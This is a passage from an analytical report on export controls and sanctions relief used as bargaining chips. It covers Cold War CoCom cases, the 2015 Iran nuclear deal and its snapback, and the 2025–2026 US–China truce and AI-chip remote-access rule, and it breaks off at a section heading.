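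The trade approvals and the SALT breakthrough came in the same month, so there may have been an unspoken connection between them. There is also some later evidence of a direct connection. Lind and Mastanduno report that State Department officials sometimes favoured easing technology controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms. Their source is a single 2023 interview with a former Carter administration official. None of these documents shows either side giving up a weapon in exchange for a licence. Trade concessions probably improved the atmosphere for SALT I, but each side accepted limits on its own weapons to get limits on the other's.

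CSIS critics of recent American policy write that before the 2020s, export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips", and that governments adjusted them only when threats, technology or an adversary's behaviour changed. The case of the gear-cutting machines contradicts this, because Laird explicitly wanted a Soviet concession in return for the licence. Wolf's 1974 RAND report, *U.S. Technology Exchange with the Soviet Union*, also treated deciding what to ask for in exchange for looser controls as an ordinary part of policy.

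The claim is closer to the truth for CoCom's shared lists. The other members refused to let Washington use the committee as a political instrument, although Kissinger did try to get credit for the British computer, which needed CoCom's approval. The Nixon administration also tried to get something in return for relaxing controls that already existed for security reasons, whereas the US government in 2025 imposed new controls on ethane in order to trade them away.

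### The ball-bearing grinders

Long-range missiles steer by gyroscopes, and accurate gyroscopes need tiny, very precise ball bearings. In August 1972 the Commerce Department approved the sale to the Soviet Union of 168 bearing-grinding machines made by the Bryant company of Vermont. In 1961 it had revoked licences for similar sales.

Four months before the approval, the committee of officials that reviewed such exports had unanimously recommended refusing the licences. Its advice reached the White House just before Nixon left for Moscow, where he signed SALT I. After he returned, the government reconsidered. A Commerce Department technician visited a Swiss bearing manufacturer, watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side, and concluded they were equally good. The Defense Department then withdrew its objection, without considering whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling.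 GAO notes that this reasoning contradicted Nixon's own stated policy, under which the availability of foreign substitutes did not justify a sale of serious military value.

Less than a year after the approval, the Soviets began flight tests of missiles with MIRVs. Critics said that the Soviets could not have put these missiles into production without the Bryant machines. But American intelligence agencies concluded that the grinders had arrived too late to be crucial to developing the missiles, and that the Soviets already had similar machines from other countries. Some American companies were by then using newer Japanese grinders instead.

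The critics had a stronger argument about quantity. An official of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that the Soviets had flown reasonably good gyroscopes before the sale, but that supplying even one missile programme required a large production capacity. American manufacturers rejected about nine in ten of their best bearing sets. More good machines could therefore have helped the Soviets equip more missiles, even if they already knew how to make the parts.

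Lind and Mastanduno say the machines "likely" improved Soviet missile guidance, and cite Gustafson, who is more doubtful. He thinks the Soviets gained something in the short term from imported grinders in general, perhaps mostly in civilian industry, but he finds it more important that they then learned to build their own. According to Soviet newspapers, the head of Bryant toured a Leningrad factory around 1970 and told his hosts that they could not copy his machines even with his drawings. By about 1974 the factory had two working copies and two machines of its own design, and in 1979 Soviet factories built 234. The Soviet press had reason to exaggerate, but its account is consistent with the end of a long dependence on imports.

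Soviet leaders decided in 1971, when trade was expanding, to try to become independent of Western suppliers. They did not need an embargo to want this, although the newspapers mention the fear that Bryant might one day refuse to sell for political reasons. Any military benefit from Bryant's machines went into warheads and missile accuracy, which SALT I had not limited.

The United States could do little if it regretted such a sale. In 1978 it licensed the export of technical data on metal coatings that were also useful in military jet engines. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, it suspended the licences and then revoked them, but by then the exporter had handed over all the data. GAO found that officials had revoked the licences based on essentially the same information they had used to approve them.

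### Easing the controls on China

American policy towards China changed for a different reason. Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing, which had become an enemy of Moscow, and in April 1971 he ended the total American embargo. In June he published a list of 47 categories of goods that companies could sell to China. CoCom abolished ChinCom in January 1972 and by March 1975 had removed 41 of the 42 items on which it treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union, leaving only computers.

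Computers had many civilian uses, but American officials feared they would also help China design nuclear warheads and improve missiles. In December 1975 the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping complained to President Gerald Ford about the restrictions. Kissinger replied that the United States would not sell China or the Soviet Union a computer capable of ten million operations per second. Like the performance limit in the January 2026 rule on AI chips, this limit applied only to the machines China bought.

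The policy was tested in 1975, when the French subsidiary of the American company Control Data applied to sell China a Cyber 172, a powerful computer for analysing surveys of offshore oil. China refused to allow American inspections to check that the computer stayed in civilian use. After more than a year, the parties agreed that a company technician would work at the site for 18 months but would not have unrestricted access to the computer. Washington approved the sale in October 1976, about a month after Mao Zedong died, and senior officials described it as a gesture of support for China's new leaders.

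Gong argues that commercial rivalry mattered as much as strategy. France, Britain and Japan wanted Chinese orders, and each pressed for looser rules when its companies stood to gain. In 1978 China spent $7.8 billion importing technology and complete industrial plants. China did not have to limit its forces in return, and it was still developing its nuclear arsenal. The concession secured political alignment against the Soviet Union and helped China modernise faster.

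### Did CoCom work?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: controls tend to spread to more and more goods, the target finds ways around them, and enforcing them strains alliances.

Controls spread partly because civilian and military technology overlap. In 1976 an American defence panel argued that the government should restrict design and manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. It also favoured controls on computers for commercial use, because it thought experience with them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. Presidents added restrictions to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. Officials also feared being blamed for removing too much from the lists. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controls over personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

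The Soviets evaded the controls on a large scale. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Western companies sometimes helped. Japan's Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier refused to sell, but reconsidered when it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment. Legal access also widened during détente, when CoCom's members requested thousands of exceptions a year.

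The worst quarrel among the allies began in 1981, when Poland's communist government declared martial law. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Yet trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10% of the allies' total trade. Lind and Mastanduno expect worse disputes over China, the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

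Others judge CoCom a success. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although they describe many of the same failures of enforcement. In *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, McLaughlin (1990) argues that superior military technology did perhaps more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union. He reasons that if spies could have obtained everything, Soviet weapons would have been as good as American ones.

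Lind and Mastanduno themselves cite some of the evidence for this view, from the economist Philip Hanson and from Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls. Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Mountain estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, but he was judging his own programme, so his figure may be too high.

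The two camps disagree more about what counts as success than about what happened. Both accept that the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it acquired. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet ministries, factories and even the national Olympic committee competing for the same IBM computer. This weakness makes it hard to tell how much of the Soviet lag came from the embargo and how much from central planning. CoCom probably delayed the Soviet military by a few years in some technologies, but it did not remove the Soviet Union's reasons to compete, and Soviet forces remained a serious threat to NATO throughout.

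### A proposal to exchange access for military cuts

As communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, the allies began to dismantle the controls. On 2 May 1990 President George H. W. Bush proposed removing or narrowing more than 40 of CoCom's 120 categories of restricted goods, and the other members agreed in June. The House of Representatives voted to go further and release all goods no more advanced than those China could already buy. China had once faced a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union, but by then it had better access to Western technology.

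McLaughlin proposed that the allies ease controls on the Soviet Union only as it cut its military spending and capabilities. The Soviet Union still had about 30,000 nuclear warheads, 50,000 tanks and 4.5 million troops, and he thought the West should demand a force no larger than the country needed to defend its own territory. The United States could hold out for this because CoCom could not release an item without American consent. The Soviet Union would also have to become a multi-party democracy with a market economy before the allies lifted almost all controls.

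Unlike Kissinger's linkage, this plan would have required the Soviets to limit their own military capabilities in exchange for access to Western technology. But it was far from a workable agreement. McLaughlin did not specify how many tanks or warheads the Soviets would have to give up for a given computer or machine tool, or who would verify the cuts. The United States would have accepted no limits on its own forces. Because he also demanded democracy, Moscow could not have earned full access through disarmament alone. CoCom had already removed 30 items from its industrial list on 1 July, a month before he published the proposal.

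## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal: limits exchanged for sanctions relief

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with six countries (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. In return, they promised to lift sanctions that cut Iran off from oil buyers and foreign banks. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is the fullest trial so far of a mixed bargain, in which one side limits itself and the other relaxes denial. McLaughlin had proposed this kind of bargain for the Soviet Union.

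### The limits on Iran's programme

Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, depending on how much of it is uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, power stations typically use 3–5%, and weapons need about 90%. Countries raise this share, a process called enrichment, by spinning the uranium as a gas in centrifuges.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. In a simplified process that loses no uranium-235, centrifuges have to remove about 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, another 180 to reach 60%, and only about 4 more to reach 90%. A stock of uranium at 60% therefore needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

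The JCPOA limited Iran's centrifuges, its stockpile of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment. The limits below come from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which includes the agreement as an annex. The earlier figures for centrifuges and uranium come from the *Overview of the Iran Deal* by Senator Manchin's office.

| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
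| Installed centrifuges | 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Level of enrichment | up to 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | enriched uranium | no uranium at all | 15 years |

Iran also promised to fill the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete and to rebuild the reactor to a design that would not make weapons-grade plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs.

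SALT I had left out MIRVs, the new technology of its day. The JCPOA did cover Iran's next generation of centrifuges, but only for a time. Iran could test them in very small numbers at first, in groups of up to 30 after eight and a half years, and with far fewer restrictions after ten.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would check that Iran kept to the limits. It could keep inspectors in Iran, measure enrichment on the production line and put electronic seals on equipment. It would also monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its main centrifuge parts for 20, so that a secret plant would also need a secret supply chain. If the agency asked to visit a site that Iran had not declared, Iran could dispute the request for up to 24 days.

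### The relief Iran received

The European Union promised to end its bans on buying Iranian oil, insuring Iranian cargoes and moving money to and from Iranian banks. It would also let those banks back into SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. The United States promised to stop penalising foreign companies that bought Iranian oil or dealt with Iranian banks, and to let Iran use oil revenue frozen in accounts abroad. Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, estimated that Iran could freely spend about $50 billion of its frozen money. The United States would also license sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets and food. Almost all other trade between the two countries remained illegal.

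The European Union agreed to "terminate" its sanctions, but the United States agreed only to "cease the application" of most of its own. Congress had written many of these into law, and the president could waive them but not repeal them. A later president could therefore bring them back without a new vote. The US administration promised not to reimpose them, but only so far as this was "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". The Iranians had good reason to notice this wording, because Congress had changed the terms of Nixon's trade agreement with Moscow through the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

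### The order of steps and the snapback

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July 2015, and the deal's commitments took effect 90 days later. Iran then put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps, and the earlier UN sanctions ended the same day, according to a later report to the Security Council. American and European relief began at the same time. For the three months before that, Iran bore the risk that it would take these steps and get no relief.

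The negotiators also agreed on a way to bring UN sanctions back, which became known as the snapback:

1. A participant that suspected a serious breach complained to a joint commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then had another 15 days, and the commission had up to five more to consider the board's opinion.
3. If the complainant was still not satisfied, it could notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions off.
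4. If no such resolution passed, all the old UN sanctions returned.

Without extensions, the process took about 65 days. The third step reversed the usual effect of the veto. Any permanent member of the Security Council can normally block new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under the snapback, the Council voted on whether to continue the relief, which the United States, Britain or France could block alone.

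Governments could not sensibly use the procedure against a small breach, because it restored all six of the earlier sanctions resolutions at once, and Iran stated in the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its own promises. Iran had no equivalent procedure, so if the other side failed to deliver, it could only stop complying.

### Relief came slowly and could end quickly

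Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within a year of sanctions relief, but large international banks mostly stayed away. Payments in dollars usually pass through American banks, which still could not deal with Iran, and many Iranian companies had ties to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force that remained under US sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion for violating American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, met European bankers in London in May 2016 to reassure them, but HSBC's chief legal officer publicly responded that the bank had no intention of doing new business with Iran.

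The negotiators had foreseen some of these problems, so the United States and the European Union promised to publish guidance on what had become legal and to avoid replacing sanctions with new red tape. But they could not order private banks to lend. Aircraft sales, which needed finance and years of production, were slow too. Iran's national airline had ordered about 180 aircraft from Airbus and Boeing but had received three when the United States left the deal.

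This made the exchange uneven. Suppose, using invented figures, that full sanctions relief is worth 100 a year to Iran, but business returns gradually and brings in only 20 in the first year and 50 in the second. If the deal collapses after two years, Iran has received 70 instead of 200, despite keeping fully to its limits from the first day.

The ease of restoring sanctions added to the delay. If a bank sees a one-in-five chance each year that sanctions will return, a five-year loan has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching its end before they do. The
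 threat of quick penalties deters cheating, but it also makes sanctions relief less valuable. The Security Council tried to reduce the risk to businesses by exempting contracts signed before any snapback, but this exemption did not cover American sanctions, which companies feared more.

Some of Iran's concessions were easier to reverse than others. It had stored its surplus centrifuges rather than destroying them, so it could reinstall many within months. Replacing the uranium it had shipped out took years, and the concrete at Arak was permanent. Part of the sanctions relief was also permanent, since later sanctions could not recover money Iran had already spent.

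The Agreed Framework of 1994, between the United States and North Korea, had a similar problem. North Korea froze the reactor that made its plutonium and the plant that extracted it, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The freeze began within weeks, but the oil often arrived late and the consortium did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. That October, the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped, and by the end of the year North Korea had expelled the inspectors. It soon restarted its reactor, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The consortium never finished the power reactors. Late delivery and North Korea's pursuit of a second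 route to the bomb both contributed to the collapse, so each side could point to a promise the other had not kept.

### From compliance to 60% enrichment

From 2016 to 2018, the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main nuclear limits. The exceptions were in 2016, when Iran's stock of heavy water, which certain reactors use, twice rose slightly above the 130 tonnes that the deal estimated Iran would need. Iran shipped the surplus abroad.

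President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups. American sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November. The European governments wanted to keep the deal, but their companies would not risk losing access to the American market. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million by mid-2019.

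Iran stayed within the limits for another year, while it pressed the Europeans to make up for its losses. It then broke them in steps:

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kg of enriched uranium, then enriched above 3.67% |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ended the additional inspections the deal had required |
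| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% |

Iranian officials described the early steps as reversible and offered to undo them if sanctions relief resumed. In effect, Iran was building bargaining chips, as the United States had done with its Safeguard missile defences. Talks with President Joe Biden's administration failed to revive the deal. One obstacle was Iran's demand for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which Biden could not give.

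By mid-2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to IAEA figures in PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so with further enrichment the stock might have supplied about ten.

### Snapback and war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its basic inspection obligations, which date from long before the JCPOA. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed enrichment sites, including Fordow. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany began the snapback of UN sanctions.

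The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had left only a "non-binding political" arrangement and that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most of the Council disagreed, and the attempt failed. The Europeans had a better claim because they had never left the deal, but their opponents disputed that they had followed its complaints procedure, which is the starting point for any snapback according to a 2025 letter circulated by the United Nations.

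On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until April 2026, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) recounts. The sanctions returned the following day. The Europeans acted when they did largely because the power to use the snapback would have lapsed on 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect.

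The mechanism worked as intended, and the old resolutions again require Iran to suspend enrichment. But the sanctions could not restore the inspectors' ability to monitor the programme. The Arms Control Association reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran declared void an inspection agreement it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo that September. The association also judges that the stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the bombing. In September 2026 the American, British, French and German governments said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that the agency had lost all ability to monitor that stock.

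Iran blames the attacks for its refusal to let inspections resume. It told IAEA members in November 2026 that it had no firm guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings to plan more strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The four Western governments call this stonewalling, and the agency sees no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Still, Coe and Vaynman identify the same concern as an obstacle in the case of Iraq.

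The United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran on 28 February 2026. A memorandum that Washington and Tehran signed in June reversed the sequence of the 2015 deal by granting Iran relief first. Iran could export oil as soon as it signed, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026), and the United States would begin lifting its naval blockade at once. The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, according to Global Times' *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026).

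Within a week they were arguing about inspections. The head of the IAEA expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said inspectors could come only after a final deal, according to Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the blockade returned six days later. In November a senior Iranian official repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran had given up most of its stock in 2015 before it received any relief, but after the American withdrawal and two rounds of bombing, it was much less willing to make concessions first.

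### Did the deal solve the problem or delay it?

Supporters stress what the limits achieved while both sides kept to the deal. American officials estimated that Iran had been two or three months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that the deal extended this to at least a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, called the deal an "effective, comprehensive solution". Supporters attribute the 60% stock to the American withdrawal, since Iran began to build it up only afterwards.

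Critics answer that Iran gave up little by complying, because it only had to wait for the limits to expire. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* warned that from the eighth year Iran could build and stockpile advanced centrifuges, which would give it a "surge capacity" once the early limits ended. The cap on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026, and the caps on uranium in January 2031. Iran's rapid progress after 2019 also suggests that it had kept most of its skills and equipment under the deal. Supporters reply that some inspections would have continued for another decade, and that 15 years left time to negotiate a successor agreement. They also argue that the United States, by leaving the deal early, caused the danger critics had feared for 2031 to arrive in 2021.

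The other main criticism is that sanctions relief could help Iran pay for its allies' weapons. Iran armed Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthis in Yemen and the Syrian government, and the deal did not require it to stop. Kerry acknowledged in January 2016 that some of the released funds would probably reach the Revolutionary Guards or groups that Washington considered terrorist. Defenders of the deal reply that the money was Iran's own, that its neglected economy needed most of it, and that Iran went on arming its allies after 2018 with far less income. Critics can accept this last point and still argue that more money would have allowed Iran to do more. Money is hard to trace inside a government's budget, so nobody can say precisely how much of the relief paid for weapons.

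The evidence favours the supporters on the period they emphasise. Iran stayed within the caps, inspectors could verify this, and the programme grew far beyond the caps once the exchange broke down. No one knows whether the deal would have stabilized the dispute, because both sides carried it out for only 28 months. Its expiry dates did give critics a reason to abandon it early, since they expected Iran to be stronger when the limits ended.

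### What differs for the United States and China

Iran was much the weaker party. In 2015 its economy was about 2% the size of America's, and American industry did not depend on anything it supplied. The United States could therefore leave the deal in 2018 with little immediate harm to itself. Iran did inflict such harm in 2026, when it blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and set off a global fuel crisis, but it did so during a war. China is better able to punish an American withdrawal because of its control of minerals, which also gives it more power to reject a one-sided deal. It has much less reason than Iran had to accept ceilings that none of the other parties share.

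The sanctions on Iran also had wide support, including China's vote in the Security Council. Washington could not use the Council against Beijing, which has a veto and would be very unlikely to give it up in a bargain. AI also has no established inspectorate like the IAEA, and no treaty like the one under which Iran had already renounced nuclear weapons.

Sanctions relief for Iran was also easier to reverse than chip deliveries to China would be. Most of the relief was a continuing permission to trade, which the United States could withdraw within months. If the United States supplied AI chips in return for Chinese safeguards, as some proposals suggest, it could not take back the chips already delivered.

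## The US–China truce on export controls, 2025–2026

At Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, the United States and China each suspended, initially for one year, measures that kept goods from the other. Most of these measures were less than a year old, and some had existed for only a few weeks. Neither country limited its own AI industry, unlike Iran, which limited its own nuclear programme in 2015 to regain access to oil buyers and banks.

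### Chips and minerals, 2022–2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and equipment for making advanced chips. It revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and expanded them again in 2024. American officials said that China used such chips to develop weapons and make faster military decisions. Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to stop its technological rise.

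The controls also covered many goods made outside the United States, because under the foreign direct product rule Washington claims authority over foreign items made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Some allies suspected a commercial motive. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, written shortly before the Busan truce, explains that China deliberately merges its civilian and defence industries, so the United States could not slow one without slowing the other. The American rationale grew from hindering the Chinese military to winning a race in AI.

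Washington also added Chinese companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. CSIS counted an average of 10 additions a year from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the companies added later had helped Russia get around export controls.

China had restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, but it had no legal system for export controls comparable to America's until 2020, when it passed a law modelled heavily on American law. In 2023 it began to require export licences for materials including gallium, germanium and graphite. Officials can easily turn a licensing system into a ban by no longer approving applications. In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium and several other materials to the United States, in retaliation for expanded American chip controls.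 It also tightened its checks on who was buying graphite and why.

### From the April tariffs to the June settlement

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced very high tariffs on imports. China responded by requiring licences to export several medium and heavy rare earths to any country, which slowed shipments immediately.

Negotiators met in Geneva in May and agreed to reduce tariffs and ease the rare-earth controls. As they were finishing, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Chinese officials were furious and said the warning undermined the agreement. Just Security could not establish whether the American trade negotiators had known about it in advance. According to CSIS, China then stopped exporting rare earths entirely.

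The United States responded by limiting sales of chip-design software and ethane and suspending licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In London in June, the two sides agreed to undo most of these restrictions. China promised to issue rare-earth licences, and the United States lifted its new controls. It soon also allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, although Chinese officials denied that this was part of the bargain.

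CSIS thinks the United States also promised, at least implicitly, not to issue new export controls on China. The administration reportedly froze new controls before the next round of talks, in Stockholm that summer, to avoid upsetting the negotiations. If such a promise is only implicit, the two governments could easily disagree about what counts as a new control.

The June settlement mostly returned both sides to where they had been in March, but China had learned how much leverage it had. The United States had created restrictions on ethane exports to get China to resume rare earth exports, which suggests that it had nothing better it was willing to trade.

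### The affiliates rule and the Busan truce

The settlement lasted about three months. On 29 September 2025 the United States issued the affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Before the rule, American suppliers needed a licence to sell to a listed company but not to its unlisted subsidiaries; afterwards, they needed one for both. The rule closed an obvious loophole, but it also put many more Chinese companies under restriction in a single day.

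China answered on 9 October with much wider rare-earth controls. It claimed authority over goods made in other countries if they contained Chinese rare earths, which CSIS describes as the Chinese counterpart of the foreign direct product rule. The controls also included their own 50% ownership rule. China added 14 companies to its "unreliable entity list", which restricts their dealings with Chinese businesses. The next day Trump announced 100% tariffs on all Chinese goods from 1 November.

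The two sides settled before that date, first in talks in Kuala Lumpur and then in Busan, where Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and kept an additional 24% tariff on hold. China suspended the new rare-earth regime and a matching tariff. It also suspended the gallium ban, even though the American chip controls that had provoked it stayed in force. In effect, China gave up its retaliation for the older controls to stop the newer ones.

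In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the arrangement until 10 January 2027. They put the extension into effect in early November, after a video call between Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026. Its dates come mostly from *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) and, for the minerals, from Xinhua.

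| Measure | Imposed by | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | United States | October 2022 | In force |
| Affiliates rule | United States | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote-access rule | United States | November 2026 | In force, with a 90-day period for existing services |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | China | December 2024 | In force |
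| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for medium and heavy rare earths | China | April 2025 | China agreed in June 2025 to issue licences |
| Wider rare-earth regime | China | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Additional 24% tariff on American goods | China | April 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

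The Straits Times gives the January date for the rare-earth regime, and Fitzgerald (2026), *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, also reports the two-month extension. Both countries have suspended special fees on each other's ships. China has also eased its restrictions on 27 American companies and organisations, but suppliers must still apply for permission to deal with them. The Commerce Ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. Chinese officials therefore see each sale in advance and could easily block these sales again.

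### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent American AI chips that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Data centres in South-East Asia built a large business serving Chinese customers.

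On 16 November 2026, the bureau released a rule to restrict this business, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence for data centres abroad that provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

The threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance is small. It equals about 760 high-end chips, or about 570 of the more powerful chips at the upper limit of the January 2026 rule, while companies that train frontier models use tens of thousands. The figure of 760 is based on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the government never enforced. That rule would have set national quotas for chip imports. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that a quota of 790 million units equalled roughly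 50,000 high-end chips, which works out at 15,800 units per chip.

The threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" data centres that share work and data over a network. A Chinese company could therefore still rent, say, 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres and use them to run finished models for customers. But if it networked the data centres to train one large model, they would probably count as linked and exceed the threshold. This fits the rule's stated purpose of hindering the training of advanced models (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

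Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text, quoted by Morrison Foerster. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre buys chips to serve a Brazilian bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, the restriction applies from then on, even if the original supplier had no part in the change. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

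The rule also requires licences for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Washington may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

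Concern for relations with China appears to have held back new controls before the rule. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that an investigation had been under way since 2024 and that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

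The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Agencies do not usually disown their rules this way. Those in Washington who wanted tougher controls had grown stronger because the Republicans had just lost the midterm elections and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

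### Early effects on the chip trade

Businesses reacted before the 90 days were up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research company SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. Malaysia has a lot to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

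The rule will not close every route. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite existing controls.

Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first went, so a server made in Taiwan and resold through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Many servers contain no AI chips, but those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of about $350,000 to $450,000, which is hard to explain without AI chips. The data make large-scale diversion likely but cannot show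 exactly how many chips were involved.

### Did the rule break the truce?

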